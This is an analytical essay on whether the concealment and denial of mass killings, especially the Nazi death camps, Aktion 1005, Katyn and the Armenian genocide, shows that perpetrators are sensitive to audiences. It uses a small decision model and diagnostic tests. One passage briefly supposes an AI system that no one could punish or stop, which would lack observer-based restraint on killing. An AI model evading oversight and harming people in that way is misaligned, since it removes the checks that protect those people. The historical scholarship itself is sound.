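# Concealment and denial of mass killings as evidence that perpetrators care about audiences

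## What is the argument from concealment?

Governments that carry out mass killings often hide them. They avoid written orders, move victims to remote places, use euphemisms for the killing, burn the bodies and later deny that it happened. This concealment is evidence that perpetrators care how audiences react, since few people bother to deceive an audience whose reaction makes no difference to them. It is harder to establish how much more the concealment shows, and in particular whether observers have ever caused perpetrators to kill fewer people.

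One example of concealment is Treblinka, a camp the SS opened in German-occupied Poland in July 1942 to kill people in gas chambers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) estimates in *Treblinka* that the camp's personnel murdered 925,000 Jews there. The SS demolished the camp in the autumn of 1943, and the work lasted until 17 November, according to the Treblinka Museum's *Liquidation of the camp*. The Germans ploughed the ground that held the ashes, planted it with lupins and built a farmhouse with bricks from the gas chambers. A Ukrainian family moved in to guard the site (USHMM describes the farmer as an ethnic German). In July 1944, with the Red Army close, the family set fire to the house and left.

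On 5 January 1944, Odilo Globocnik, the SS officer in charge of Treblinka and the similar camps Belzec and Sobibor, reported on the arrangement to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. He wrote that each camp had a small farmstead "for purposes of surveillance" and that the occupants needed continuous pay. He also asked for a quick audit of his accounts, because the other files were already gone and he still had to destroy the financial records. The historian Christopher Browning quotes the papers in an expert report of 2000, now on the website HDOT (Holocaust Denial on Trial).

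By then the victims were dead, and no court, newspaper or parliament in occupied Poland could hold the SS to account. Yet a government that had killed nearly a million people at one site was paying a farmer to make it look as if the killings had never happened. It must have cared how someone would react. It is unclear who that was, and whether they could have saved anyone.

### Killing, hiding and denying

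Mass killing is the intentional killing of a large number of people who are not fighting. Researchers set different thresholds for "large". The Early Warning Project, which ranks countries by their risk of such violence, counts an episode when an armed group's deliberate actions kill at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group within a year. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino set the threshold at 50,000 deaths within five years, according to a description of his book *Final Solutions* from the Open University of Israel. For a study of concealment, the threshold matters less than intent. The Early Warning Project includes deaths from forced starvation, relocation and labour if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected them, and these are the deaths a government can most easily pass off as wartime hardship.

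Genocide is a legal term with a narrower meaning than mass killing. The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined it in 1944. According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, the 1948 Genocide Convention covers five kinds of act, including killing, when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. The definition excludes political groups, so a government can murder very large numbers of its opponents without committing genocide in law. Intent is the hardest element to prove, so a guilty government has a practical reason to leave no written orders. The Nazi leadership acted before the Convention existed, but it also left gaps in the written record. In *Operation Reinhard* (1984), the historian Yitzhak Arad noted that no written order from Himmler to Globocnik about the three camps had come to light. Either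 Himmler never wrote one or somebody destroyed it.

Concealment, euphemism and denial often occur together, but they are distinct. Concealment keeps an act or its evidence from other people through secrecy, disguise or the destruction of traces. A euphemism is an official word that stands for killing without naming it. Denial is a public claim that the killing did not happen, that others did it, or that it was something else. A form from July 1942, which Browning also cites, combines concealment and euphemism. Globocnik's staff had to acknowledge rules that bound them to silence and forbade photography in the camps, and the form called the operation "Jewish resettlement".

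The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, sorted denials by what the speaker denies. A literal denial rejects the fact itself. An interpretive denial admits that something happened but gives it a different meaning. An implicatory denial accepts both the fact and its usual name but rejects the moral or political consequences that would normally follow. Cohen had encountered all three after he and a colleague, Daphna Golan, began investigating the torture of Palestinian detainees for an Israeli human rights organisation in 1990. Official and mainstream responses included claims that the torture did not happen (literal), that something happened but it was not torture (interpretive), and that it was morally justified (implicatory).

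Cohen treats euphemism as a tool of interpretive denial, and the killers had the euphemism "resettlement" ready before anyone accused them. Implicatory denial is different, because a government that admits a massacre and calls it deserved is not hiding it. Cohen also allows that a denial can be sincere. If an official honestly believes that no massacre took place, his denial is not evidence of what the killers feared. Honest denials also become harder to tell from knowing ones as the decades pass.

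### Who might be watching

An audience is any group whose reaction to the killing could matter to the perpetrator. The possible audiences have very different powers.

| Audience | What it could do to the perpetrator |
| --- | --- |
| Victims | Flee, hide, revolt |
| Subordinates | Refuse orders, work slowly, talk, break down |
| Home public | Protest, shelter victims, withdraw support from the government |
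| Allies | Refuse to hand over people under their control, end cooperation |
| Neutral states | Protest, restrict trade, take in refugees, pass on what their diplomats see |
| Enemies | Publicise the killing, retaliate, intervene, refuse a negotiated peace |
| Courts | Try and punish individuals, usually after a defeat or a change of government |
| Posterity | Condemn the perpetrator's cause, demand reparations from successor governments |

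An audience that is neither perpetrator nor victim is a third party, and it is third parties that people usually have in mind when they hope that publicity will protect someone. Much of the deception around a killing has other targets. Treblinka's arrival platform had a sham railway station with a wooden clock and invented timetables, and its audience was the people getting off the trains. The psychologist Ralph Erber, in *Deception, Perpetrators*, an encyclopedia article, argues that the organisers of genocide need willing executioners, victims who do not resist and bystanders who stay passive, and that deception helps with each. As examples of bystanders who did not adopt the official lie he gives the rescue of seven thousand Jews from Denmark in small boats and Bulgaria's refusal, in the face of public demonstrations, to surrender its Jewish population. (The Bulgarian case is less clean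 than that. USHMM records deportations to Treblinka from Thrace and Macedonia, which Bulgaria occupied.)

Brian Martin (2009) argues in *Managing outrage over genocide* that an atrocity backfires on its perpetrators only if people see it as unfair, excessive or otherwise a breach of a norm, and word of it reaches receptive audiences. Concealment is meant to limit the spread of information, while euphemism and interpretive denial are meant to change how people who already know that something happened judge it. Martin adds that if no audience that matters objects to the killing, the perpetrators have no outrage to manage.

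### The argument, step by step

The argument from concealment starts with the farmhouse at Treblinka and many acts like it, and ends with a claim about what holds killers back:

1. Governments that carry out mass killings spend money, labour and time on hiding them.
2. They would not bear these costs unless some audience's reaction mattered to them.
3. So they are sensitive to audiences: their choices change with what an audience knows or would do.
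4. So observers restrain killing.
5. So an agent that could hide its acts perfectly, or that had no observer to fear, would lack this restraint.

Restraint here means killing fewer people, killing them later, or not killing at all. A government that kills the same number of people less visibly has not shown restraint.

Historians can test whether killers spend money and effort on hiding their crimes, because concealment leaves traces such as wages, secrecy forms, and witnesses who smelled the fires. Testing whether they do so because an audience matters requires evidence of motive. Martin's account of East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, at least shows that killers can have good reason to care about an audience. Indonesian forces committed many massacres there that censorship kept largely unknown abroad. On 12 November 1991, troops opened fire on a funeral procession in the capital,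 Dili, in front of Western journalists, who photographed and filmed it. Someone smuggled the videotape out, and international support for East Timorese independence grew enormously. Any government that watched this happen had reason to fear cameras. Only the details of a particular case can show whether killers hid a massacre for that reason, or to keep the victims calm or spare the nerves of the men doing the shooting.

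One test of whether perpetrators are sensitive to an audience is whether their conduct changes when the audience's knowledge or attention changes. Rwanda is a hard case because the killers of 1994, who murdered between half a million and a million Tutsi and moderate Hutu from April to June, did much of it in the open. Drawing on published histories, Martin nonetheless finds that the leaders grew bolder when Western governments evacuated their citizens, and moved from large public massacres to smaller, less visible killings as international scrutiny increased. But the killings may have become smaller because the killers had attacked the crowds sheltering in churches and schools early on, so fewer large groups remained. If Martin is right, Rwanda supports the claim that killers are sensitive to observers but not the claim that observers restrain them, since the leaders responded to scrutiny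 by becoming more discreet.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Paying the farmer at Treblinka shows that someone in the SS thought secrecy was worth more than a farmer's wages, but not that anyone there valued it more than the killing, as restraint would have required. When hiding takes little money or effort, a killer will hide whether he cares a little or a great deal about observers. Easy hiding also removes part of the reason for restraint, because it makes him less likely to have to face them.

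The historical record is also biased, because it shows concealment only by governments that went ahead and killed. If fear of exposure ever stopped a government from starting, there would be no graves and perhaps no documents. So concealed massacres cannot by themselves show how much killing observers prevent. Better evidence comes from cases in which killings were exposed while they were still going on, and from statistical comparisons between governments under more and less scrutiny.

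The last step of the argument cannot be tested directly. A perfectly hidden massacre would not be in the record, and every government in the record had rivals, subjects or successors to worry about. Applying the argument to an agent with nobody to fear, such as a state with total control or an AI system that no one could punish or stop, is therefore extrapolation. Even if the argument holds, such an agent would lack only one restraint and might still have other reasons not to kill.

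### Three cases

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews between 1941 and 1945, in mass shootings, ghettos and camps. Arad gives 1.7 million as a conservative estimate of the number killed at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka alone. The German state hid the killing while it was going on and lost the war before it could finish destroying the evidence.

Between the spring of 1915 and the autumn of 1916, massacres, deportation, starvation and exposure killed at least 664,000, and possibly as many as 1.2 million, of the Ottoman Empire's about 1.5 million Armenians, according to USHMM's *The Armenian Genocide (1915-16)*. Successive Turkish governments have denied that the deaths were deliberate killings, and they continued to do so long after everyone who gave the orders had died.

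The Soviet case is much smaller. In the spring of 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet security police, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army and police officers, and buried several thousand in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. That total is below Valentino's threshold, and captured officers are not civilians in the Early Warning Project's sense, but they were disarmed and posed no threat to their guards. After Germany announced in April 1943 that it had found the graves, the Soviet government blamed the Germans and did not admit responsibility until 1990.

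## What can hiding a killing show about the killer?

A government that denies a massacre for decades, as the Soviet Union did after Katyn, seems to concede that others would hold the massacre against it. Several theories treat hiding or excusing a wrong as an acknowledgment of the norm against it, that is, of the shared expectation that people or states ought not to do it. Read closely, the theories support a weaker claim, and they leave open how much the norm influences a killer who has reasons to kill.

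### Does hiding acknowledge a norm?

Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, he wrote, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "break a treaty whenever the safety of the state requires it". A ruler who announced that maxim would defeat its purpose, because no one would make treaties with him. Kant reasoned that if a plan must be kept secret to avoid universal opposition, people would oppose it because it threatens them unjustly.

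A plan to murder a city's Jews fails this test, since its intended victims would flee if they heard of it. But many decent plans fail it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia, which would be useless if the state announced the date. Both the SS and the people who sheltered Jews from it kept quiet because disclosure would have ruined their plans. The philosopher David Luban suggested that the need for secrecy is a sign of injustice only if the opposition it avoids would be at least partly justified, and the encyclopedia endorses this change. But the revised test separates the rescuers from the SS only for someone who already knows which of them was in the right. Secrecy alone shows that a person expects opposition, but not that he thinks it is justified.

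Kant also warned that being able to announce a plan openly does not prove that it is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. A government may therefore kill openly because it is strong, not because it is convinced that it is right, and another may kill in secret only because it is less secure.

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the social theorist Jon Elster argued that a speaker in a debate about the common good cannot say that he wants a policy only because it benefits him. He has to at least pretend to care about the common good. Elster also assumed that people who pretend for long enough come to hold the preferences they faked. In a 1998 essay, he called the effect of an audience on speakers the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", but the surrounding passage makes a more modest claim, that publicity "does not eliminate base motives,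 but forces and induces speakers to hide them". He also thought that audiences push speakers to be consistent, since a speaker looks opportunistic if he drops a principle once it stops serving him.

The evidence for the civilising effect is weak. Naurin (2007) tested it on business lobbyists, using interviews with consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and a set of previously confidential lobbying letters, and concluded that the positive force of publicity "seems to be overrated". In his earlier data, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lobbyists appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Lobbyists are very different from governments that kill, so these findings don't settle much. A bigger difficulty is that Elster's mechanism works on people who speak. Critics can hold a minister to his claim that a deportation is humane resettlement, but they have no such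 claim to use against an officer who says nothing. Even the minister can keep his story consistent by hiding the killings better rather than stopping them.

The "spiral model", published in 1999 by the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, describes five phases through which repressive governments may come to respect human rights: repression, denial, tactical concessions, formal acceptance of the norms, and behaviour that follows them. Risse and Ropp restate the model in *Introduction and overview* (2013), where they write that denial starts once campaigners have gathered enough information to accuse the government.

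Denial in this model chiefly means rejecting the norm, not claiming that nothing happened. Risse and Ropp describe officials who reply "How dare you!" and refuse to accept that international norms are valid or that outsiders have any jurisdiction. Such a denial can't count as an admission that the norm binds the government. The phase still matters to Risse and Ropp because any exchange with critics "opened the door to the process of international socialization", through which states come to adopt the norms of a wider community. Later the government may free a few prisoners to quiet its critics, and this concession strengthens local campaigners. Concealment hinders this process, because the lack of information in the repression phase made it very hard to convince leaders that they had anything to deny.

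It is unclear how much of the eventual improvement comes from restraint by the original perpetrators. In *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices* (1999), Risse and Sikkink write that an officer who stops ordering executions might have changed his mind, care about his country's image, or fear punishment, and that researchers often cannot find out which. In their account, the old leaders generally stay unpersuaded. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines adopted some human rights norms for instrumental reasons, but the character of the state changed only when Corazon Aquino replaced him. In *Human Rights* (2012), Risse and Börzel report that improvements in authoritarian countries in the original case studies almost always came from regime change, with Morocco the one exception. They also correct the model on two points that bear on concealment. States with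 enough economic, military or social resources can resist outside pressure, and naming and shaming works only if the target, or an audience that matters in the process, believes in the norm.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, applied a legal version of this idea in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The case concerned American intervention in Nicaragua, which the United States justified as the collective defence of other states against armed attack. The judges had to decide what was required by customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. States had often broken the rule against using force, but the court held in paragraph 186 of its judgment that perfect compliance is unnecessary. If a state acts against a recognised rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within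 the rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the excuse is valid.

This is about whether a rule is valid, and a rule can remain valid while a particular state violates it. Under paragraph 184, the judges must also confirm from practice that a rule exists, so states' words are not enough. Most importantly, paragraph 186 concerns states that act and then offer a public justification. A government that kills in secret offers none, so the paragraph applies much better to interpretive denial than to concealment. Paragraph 200 is more relevant to concealment. There the judges discuss the duty under the United Nations Charter to report acts of self-defence at once, and accept that a missing report may help to show whether the state itself believed it was acting in self-defence.

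### A model of the choice to hide

None of this shows how much an audience's judgement matters to the killer compared with what the killer hopes to gain. A small decision model, with invented numbers for illustration, makes the question more precise. Political scientists have built fuller models of the choice between open and concealed repression.

Suppose a government can kill a group of people openly, kill them in secret, or refrain. Killing them is worth B to the government. If an audience finds out, its reaction costs A. Hiding the killing costs c, in labour, delay and payments, and it fails with probability p. The government's payoffs are then:

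- open killing: B − A
- hidden killing: B − c − pA
- refraining: 0

Hiding beats open killing when B − c − pA > B − A. The B cancels, which leaves A(1 − p) > c, or A > c/(1 − p). Hiding beats refraining when B − c − pA > 0, or A < (B − c)/p. So the government hides the killing only if

c/(1 − p) < A < (B − c)/p.

With B = 10, c = 4 and p = 0.2, the lower bound is 4/0.8 = 5 and the upper bound is 6/0.2 = 30. If p rises to 0.5, the bounds move to 8 and 12.

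| Cost of exposure (A) | Open killing | Hidden killing, p = 0.2 | Best choice, p = 0.2 | Hidden killing, p = 0.5 | Best choice, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 5.4 | Kill openly | 4.5 | Kill openly |
| 9 | 1 | 4.2 | Hide | 1.5 | Hide |
| 25 | −15 | 1 | Hide | −6.5 | Refrain |
| 35 | −25 | −1 | Refrain | −11.5 | Refrain |

A historian who discovers a hidden killing by this government, at p = 0.2, can therefore infer that A was between 5 and 30. The government cared enough about exposure to hide the killing, but not enough to refrain from it given the good chance of getting away with it. People who argue from concealment usually rely on the lower bound and overlook the upper one.

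The ceiling depends on the odds of exposure as well as on the audience. At A = 25, hidden killing is worth 1 to the government when p, the chance of exposure, is 0.2. If p rises to 0.5, perhaps because a foreign consulate has opened nearby, the same killing is worth −6.5 and the government does better to refrain, even though it fears the audience's reaction no more than before. As p approaches zero, the ceiling rises without limit. A government certain of its secrecy would therefore never refrain because of an audience, provided it gained more from the killing than it lost by hiding it.

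Values of A between 5 and 30 also cover two different situations. If hiding were impossible, a government with A between 5 and 10 would kill openly, since B − A would still be positive, so secrecy is only a convenience for it. A government with A between 10 and 30 would refrain if it had to act in the open, and it kills only because it can hide. The second situation best supports the argument from concealment, because observers would restrain the government if they could see what it was doing, but a mass grave looks the same in both situations.

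The record of killings can mislead because it omits the ones that were prevented. Take 100 governments like this one, with A spread evenly from 0 to 50. When p is 0.2, 10 of them kill openly, 50 kill in secret and 40 refrain. Historians would find at most 60 killings, five-sixths of them hidden. When p is 0.5, 16 kill openly, 8 kill in secret and 76 refrain, so there are 24 killings, two-thirds of them open. Observers prevent 36 more killings in the second case, but someone who measured their importance by the share of killings that were hidden would conclude that it had fallen.

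In practice p depends both on whether somebody finds a document or a grave and on what audiences infer without one. Joseph and Malis (2024) point out in *Cover Stories*, a formal analysis of secret foreign interventions, that audiences draw inferences from circumstantial evidence. If an outcome suits a government and was unlikely to come about by chance, people will suspect that government without proof. When the CIA overthrew President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954, its planners expected many Latin Americans to blame the United States anyway. Washington had taken public measures against Arbenz through the Organization of American States, and afterwards it cited these as a cover story. A vanished population is also circumstantial evidence, so a killer has reason both to hide the bodies and to supply an explanation, such as resettlement.

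Joseph and Malis assume that leaders want a good reputation with some audience. The small model likewise assumes a penalty A for exposure, so it can't be used to show that any real government felt one. It also treats killing as all or nothing, although governments decide how many people to kill and when. Finally, the penalty in the model is the same whenever exposure comes. Exposure during a killing could save people, but ten years later it is too late for that, and the penalty may also be much smaller.

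### Other reasons to hide

The algebra would be the same if A stood for a revolt by the victims instead of protests abroad. The SS used a sham railway station at Treblinka to prevent resistance. It was therefore sensitive to what its victims knew, but that sensitivity made the killing easier.

Secrecy and euphemism may also spare the conscience of the people who do the work. A clerk who schedules "resettlement" trains does not have to write down that the passengers will be killed. If this is the reason for the euphemism, some of the killers have absorbed a norm against murder, which secrecy towards outsiders alone would not show. The euphemism is meant to let them keep working despite that norm.

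A government may instead fear reprisals, for example against its own soldiers in enemy hands. Joseph and Malis list retaliation by the target among the reasons for covert action, along with disapproval by third parties and punishment by voters at home. Fear of retaliation does not require shared morality. Risse and Sikkink borrow the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between rules of the form "Do X to get Y" and norms of the form "Good people do X". A killer who fears reprisals follows a rule of the first kind, and he will stop following it when the enemy can no longer strike back.

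Fear of prosecution is a similar but more personal motive. An official may hide a killing that his government would defend, because he himself could go to prison. How plausible this motive is depends on when the killing happened. British officials arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in 1998 at the request of Spanish judges, and the arrest surprised even Risse and Sikkink, who were studying Chile at the time. Fear of a foreign court is therefore an unlikely motive for a dictator who hid killings in the 1970s, though he may well have worried about courts at home.

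Finally, there may be hardly any motive for the secrecy. Armies and security services routinely classify operations, and a clerk may issue the same secrecy form for a massacre as for an ammunition depot. In the model, routine brings c close to zero, and the floor c/(1 − p) falls with it, so the secrecy is almost no evidence that anyone cared about an audience.

These reasons can operate together, and different officials in the same operation can have different ones.

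### Four tests

Four questions help separate the possible reasons for hiding a killing. The table gives the answers to expect if each reason were the only one. The last row is the reason people usually have in mind when they hope world opinion holds killers back.

| Reason for hiding | Does secrecy outlast the victims? | Does it respond to foreign publicity? | Does it extend to internal papers? | Is it aimed at people who could not punish? |
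| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep victims from resisting | No | Only if the news could reach the victims | No | Yes, at the victims |
| Spare the killers' conscience | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes, at the killers themselves |
| Avoid reprisals | Only while the enemy can strike | Yes | Only if papers might leak | No |
| Avoid prosecution | Yes | Yes, if a trial becomes likelier | Yes | No |
| Bureaucratic habit | Yes, if it takes no new effort | No | Yes | Yes, at everyone alike |
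| Protect a reputation with third parties | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Secrecy that continues after the victims are dead cannot be meant to deceive them. The farmhouse at Treblinka could not have been meant to deceive the camp's own prisoners, although in early 1944 the SS still had other Jewish communities to deceive. It also matters whether the secrecy took fresh effort. A file can stay closed for thirty years out of habit, but paying a farmer to live on top of the ashes required a decision and a budget.

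A perpetrator's response to foreign publicity is probably the best evidence that third parties matter to them, because a report in a foreign newspaper should change neither conscience nor routine. The order to hide the killings must come after the report, though, and ideally refer to it. Timing is hard to interpret in war, because a retreating army could burn bodies either because it is losing control of the graves or because foreign journalists are taking an interest in them. Perpetrators may also respond to publicity by killing the same number of people somewhere less visible.

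Internal papers can be hard to interpret. If officials write plainly to one another and lie only to outsiders, the lie is meant for outsiders. If they use euphemisms even in secret files, they may be sparing their own feelings, following office style, or protecting themselves in case an enemy captures the archive. Habits of public speech can also carry over into private. Naurin found that business lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of public debate even in private meetings.

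The last test is whether killers took trouble to deceive people who had no means of punishing them. If they did, fear of punishment is a poor explanation, and the wish to be thought well of is a better one. But powerless people talk to powerful ones. A villager could not put an SS officer on trial but could tell someone who might pass the news to London. The test is clearest when a government still denies a killing after everyone who ordered it has died, because nobody is left to prosecute. By then, however, the people denying it are not the killers, so their motives are weak evidence of what the killers feared.

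## From whom did the Nazi leadership hide the death camps?

The Nazi leadership hid the death camps from several audiences and used different methods for each. Camp staff deceived the victims so that they would go to the gas chambers without a struggle. The SS staged a model ghetto for Danish and Red Cross visitors. The head of the order police stopped allowing execution figures to be sent by radio because the enemy might be listening. But when Heinrich Himmler explained the secrecy to other Nazi leaders in October 1943, he talked about the German people and did not mention any foreign audience.

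### Official words for killing

Officials who used the best-known Nazi euphemism, "special treatment" (*Sonderbehandlung*), knew from the start that it meant killing. In a decree of 20 September 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, told police departments that certain enemies of the state should receive special treatment, and explained that he meant execution. Six days later the writer of an office memo put "execution" in brackets after the term. In October 1941 a police report from Vitebsk in Belorussia announced the "complete liquidation" of the ghetto's Jews and put the number due for special treatment at about 3,000.

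By 1943 Himmler thought that too many people understood the euphemism "special treatment". He had commissioned a statistician, Richard Korherr, to count the Jews who had disappeared from Europe, and that April he judged the finished report good camouflage and perhaps useful later. On 10 April an aide told Korherr to remove "special treatment of the Jews" wherever it occurred, and to write instead on page 9 that the Jews had been "guided through" camps in occupied and annexed Poland.

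The report was top secret, so it is not obvious whom the new wording could deceive. PHDN, a French website about Holocaust denial, holds that Himmler meant the report to document the SS's work for posterity. If so, he wanted later readers to know the result without being told plainly how the SS had achieved it. He may also have worried about a leak. Four months earlier the Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews, but he did not mention the condemnation in his instruction.

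The philosopher Berel Lang pointed out that officials used the disguised language among themselves, and that even those who had laid down the language rules did so. The architectural historian Robert Jan van Pelt concluded that the Nazis were the first Holocaust deniers, because they were trying to deny to themselves what they were doing. His evidence includes a letter of 29 January 1943 in which Karl Bischoff, who ran the building office at Auschwitz, called a basement in a new crematorium a "gassing cellar". Someone underlined the term and marked the letter for a colleague's attention. Whoever did this could have had a troubled conscience, but it looks at least as much like an attempt to enforce the office's rules. Johann Kremer, a doctor at Auschwitz, wrote in his diary in September 1942 that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy beside what he had just seen, and still called it a "special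 action". Since he wasn't hiding the horror from himself, he probably used the official term out of habit.

### Staff and victims

The secrecy form that Odilo Globocnik's men signed in July 1942 bound them even after they left the service. Hermann Höfle, who ran Globocnik's staff, instructed them on it. In a Times of Israel interview, *They discovered 'the terrifying internal mechanisms of genocide'*, Christian Jennings argues that Höfle's own example encouraged lower-ranking perpetrators to keep the details to themselves. A lifelong duty of silence goes well beyond what the SS needed to keep arriving victims calm. But such forms are often routine, so this one is weak evidence of any particular fear. The ban on photography is stronger evidence, since a photograph could convince a stranger who would dismiss a rumour.

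The Germans also deceived their victims. At Blagovshchina, a wood near Minsk where they shot deported and local Jews, they kept up the pretence of resettlement until the last moment. They inventoried valuables and handed out receipts, as Smilovitsky describes in *Operation 1005 in Belorussia* (2017).

The historian Bart van der Boom studied 164 Dutch wartime diaries, which give some idea of how well this kind of deception worked. Thirty-five of the diarists mentioned gassing, but half of the Jewish diarists called the destination of the trains a great unknown, and many people expected hard labour that at least some would survive. Van der Boom argues that Jews would have gone into hiding if they had known the truth. Prisoners who did know it rose up at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibor in October. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, Himmler responded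 to the Sobibor revolt by having tens of thousands of Jews in Poland shot and the remaining camps of Globocnik's operation dismantled.

### A staged ghetto for foreign visitors

Theresienstadt, a garrison town north of Prague that the SS turned into a ghetto, is the clearest case of deception aimed at third parties, though it was first meant to deceive Germans. At the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, Heydrich coordinated the "final solution" with other ministries and proposed sending elderly Jews and decorated Jewish veterans to Theresienstadt. He expected this to end the many appeals on their behalf.

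In October 1943 the Germans deported about 470 Jews from Denmark to Theresienstadt. Danish officials kept asking after them, and in November Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, agreed to keep them there and let a delegation visit. To prepare for the visit the SS made prisoners paint house fronts, plant gardens and build a playground. In May 1944 it sent about 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that the ghetto would look less crowded. On 23 June two Danish officials and Maurice Rossel of the International Committee of the Red Cross followed a planned route past prisoners who had rehearsed their parts. Rossel wrote a favourable report and accepted the claim that nobody was sent on from Theresienstadt to other camps. That autumn the SS deported about 18,000 more people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz.

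The Red Cross could not punish anyone in Berlin, although Germany valued Denmark's cooperation and food exports. So the SS spent months preparing for visitors who could do little except think badly of it and tell others. The Danish prisoners benefited from the attention, as the SS kept its promise and most of them survived. But the SS also deported 7,500 people in May because of the coming inspection.

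The SS may have planned something similar at Auschwitz. In September 1943 it sent 5,006 Jews there from Theresienstadt with the note "SB six months", where SB stood for "special treatment". It kept them in a separate family camp and gassed those still alive six months later. Some historians believe the SS wanted families on hand in case the Red Cross asked to see them.

### The order to stop radioing the figures

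In the summer of 1941, battalions of the German order police shot Jews behind the eastern front and radioed the totals to Berlin. British codebreakers were reading the messages. Benson's *SIGINT and the Holocaust* lists reports from July and August, including 1,153 Jews shot in one action and 4,200 in another. On 24 August, Winston Churchill said in a broadcast that "German police troops" were carrying out scores of thousands of executions. He did not reveal how he knew, but a careful listener in Berlin might have guessed that the British were reading police messages.

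Kurt Daluege, the head of the order police, then ordered his commanders to send information about mass murder by courier. Benson gives no date for the order. Historians usually place it on 13 September 1941, three weeks after the broadcast, though Daluege's concern is also dated to October. According to The Irish Times' *Churchill told systematic murder of Jews started as early as 1941*, the codebreakers noted that he feared interception and had begun calling the shootings "action according to the usage of war". Churchill's speech may well have alarmed him, but any commander who suspected that his cipher was weak would have taken the same precaution with other secrets.

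The order changed the reports, but the shootings continued. At the end of September German units killed more than 33,000 Jews in two days at Babi Yar, a ravine in Kiev. British codebreakers were also responsible for some of the later omissions in the British summaries. In September they wrote that executions of Jews recurred so often that they had stopped including the figures in their daily transcripts.

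The SS did eventually send some of its figures by radio. On 11 January 1943, Höfle radioed the number of Jews killed in four camps by the end of 1942, which was 1,274,166. He identified the camps by single letters, and the British decrypted the message but apparently did not understand it. The same number appears in Korherr's report beside the words that Himmler had changed. Other radio reports hid the killing by accident. The concentration camps reported daily prisoner totals, but, as Benson explains, these omitted most of the people gassed on arrival because the SS never registered them.

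### Burning the bodies

In June 1942 Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, ordered Paul Blobel to erase the traces of the mass shootings in the East. Blobel had commanded one of the shooting units, including at Babi Yar. In his 1947 affidavit, printed in Yad Vashem's *Evidence by Blobel on the Burning of Bodies*, Blobel said the order was so secret that Müller forbade any correspondence about it. He had to travel to the regional commanders to tell them.

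The operation, code-named Aktion 1005, began at Chelmno, a death camp in annexed Poland. Over the next year it spread to Belzec, Treblinka, Sobibor and Auschwitz, and in June 1943 it reached the occupied Soviet Union, according to Yad Vashem's *Aktion 1005*. Prisoners, most of them Jewish, dug up the bodies, stacked them between layers of timber and burned them. The Germans then had the ground levelled and replanted, and killed the prisoners to keep the operation secret.

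The work took a great deal of labour and material. Smilovitsky recounts that a special unit at Blagovshchina opened 34 mass graves between 27 October and 15 December 1943 and dug up the bodies of 150,000 people. Peasants from two districts delivered 5,000 cubic metres of logs for a cremation pit nearby. Germany took this precaution while it was retreating and short of fuel and transport.

Yad Vashem attributes the operation to destroy the victims' bodies to the reports of mass murder that had begun to reach Western countries by the summer of 1942. This date fits only roughly, since Smilovitsky puts the planning in the spring. Blobel recalled that he was to report to Heydrich as well as Müller, and Czech agents fatally wounded Heydrich on 27 May. The first detailed report on the murder of Poland's Jews, by the Bund, a Jewish socialist party, reached London only that month, and the BBC broadcast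 parts of it on 2 June. If Heydrich took part in the decision, earlier publicity must have prompted it. The Soviet government had published accounts of German massacres in January and April.

Fear of the advancing Red Army is a poor explanation for why the Germans started burning bodies. They burned the first ones in June 1942 at Chelmno, hundreds of kilometres behind the front, when Germany was about to launch the offensive that took its troops to Stalingrad. A government expecting to lose ground would have begun in the east. It is more believable that the leadership feared what even a small retreat could expose. It had seen this happen the previous winter, when the Red Army briefly retook the town of Kerch in Crimea and photographed a ditch full of murdered Jews there.

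The approaching front does explain the later pace. Blobel took the order to Kiev in September 1942, but the local commander, Max Thomas, was reluctant and there was no fuel for the pyres, and nothing happened until the following summer. In August 1943 Blobel watched a grave 55 metres long burn for two days, and the Red Army took Kiev in November. The Katyn graves may have added to the urgency. Germany had begun using them for propaganda in April 1943, so its leaders knew how damaging an exposed mass grave could be. The burning began in the occupied Soviet Union two months later, though Blobel didn't mention any connection.

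The decaying bodies were a problem in themselves. At Sobibor the graves swelled and stank in the heat of 1942, and the SS at Auschwitz worried about the groundwater. This helps to explain why the death camps came first, since their graves were large, recent and close to the guards' quarters. But public health can't explain Müller's ban on correspondence, or the burnings Blobel saw near Reval (now Tallinn) in 1944, where his men opened four or five graves in a marsh at least 20 kilometres from the city, each with only 20 to 30 bodies in it.

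The wish to keep evidence from outsiders is the only motive that explains the whole operation from 1942 to 1944. Concerns about hygiene probably sped it up in the camps, and the Soviet advance sped it up in the east. Blobel's testimony calls for some caution, because he was about to stand trial, faced a possible death sentence, and had reason to talk about burning bodies rather than shooting people. He said the retreat prevented him from finishing.

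### The four tests

The tests from the previous section give different results for different methods.

| Method | Main audience | Outlasts the victims? | Responds to foreign publicity? | Extends to internal papers? | Aimed at people who could not punish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euphemisms | Officials, the home public, posterity | Yes | No clear sign | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Staff secrecy pledges | Anyone the staff might tell | Yes | No clear sign | Yes, the form itself used a euphemism | Yes, in part |
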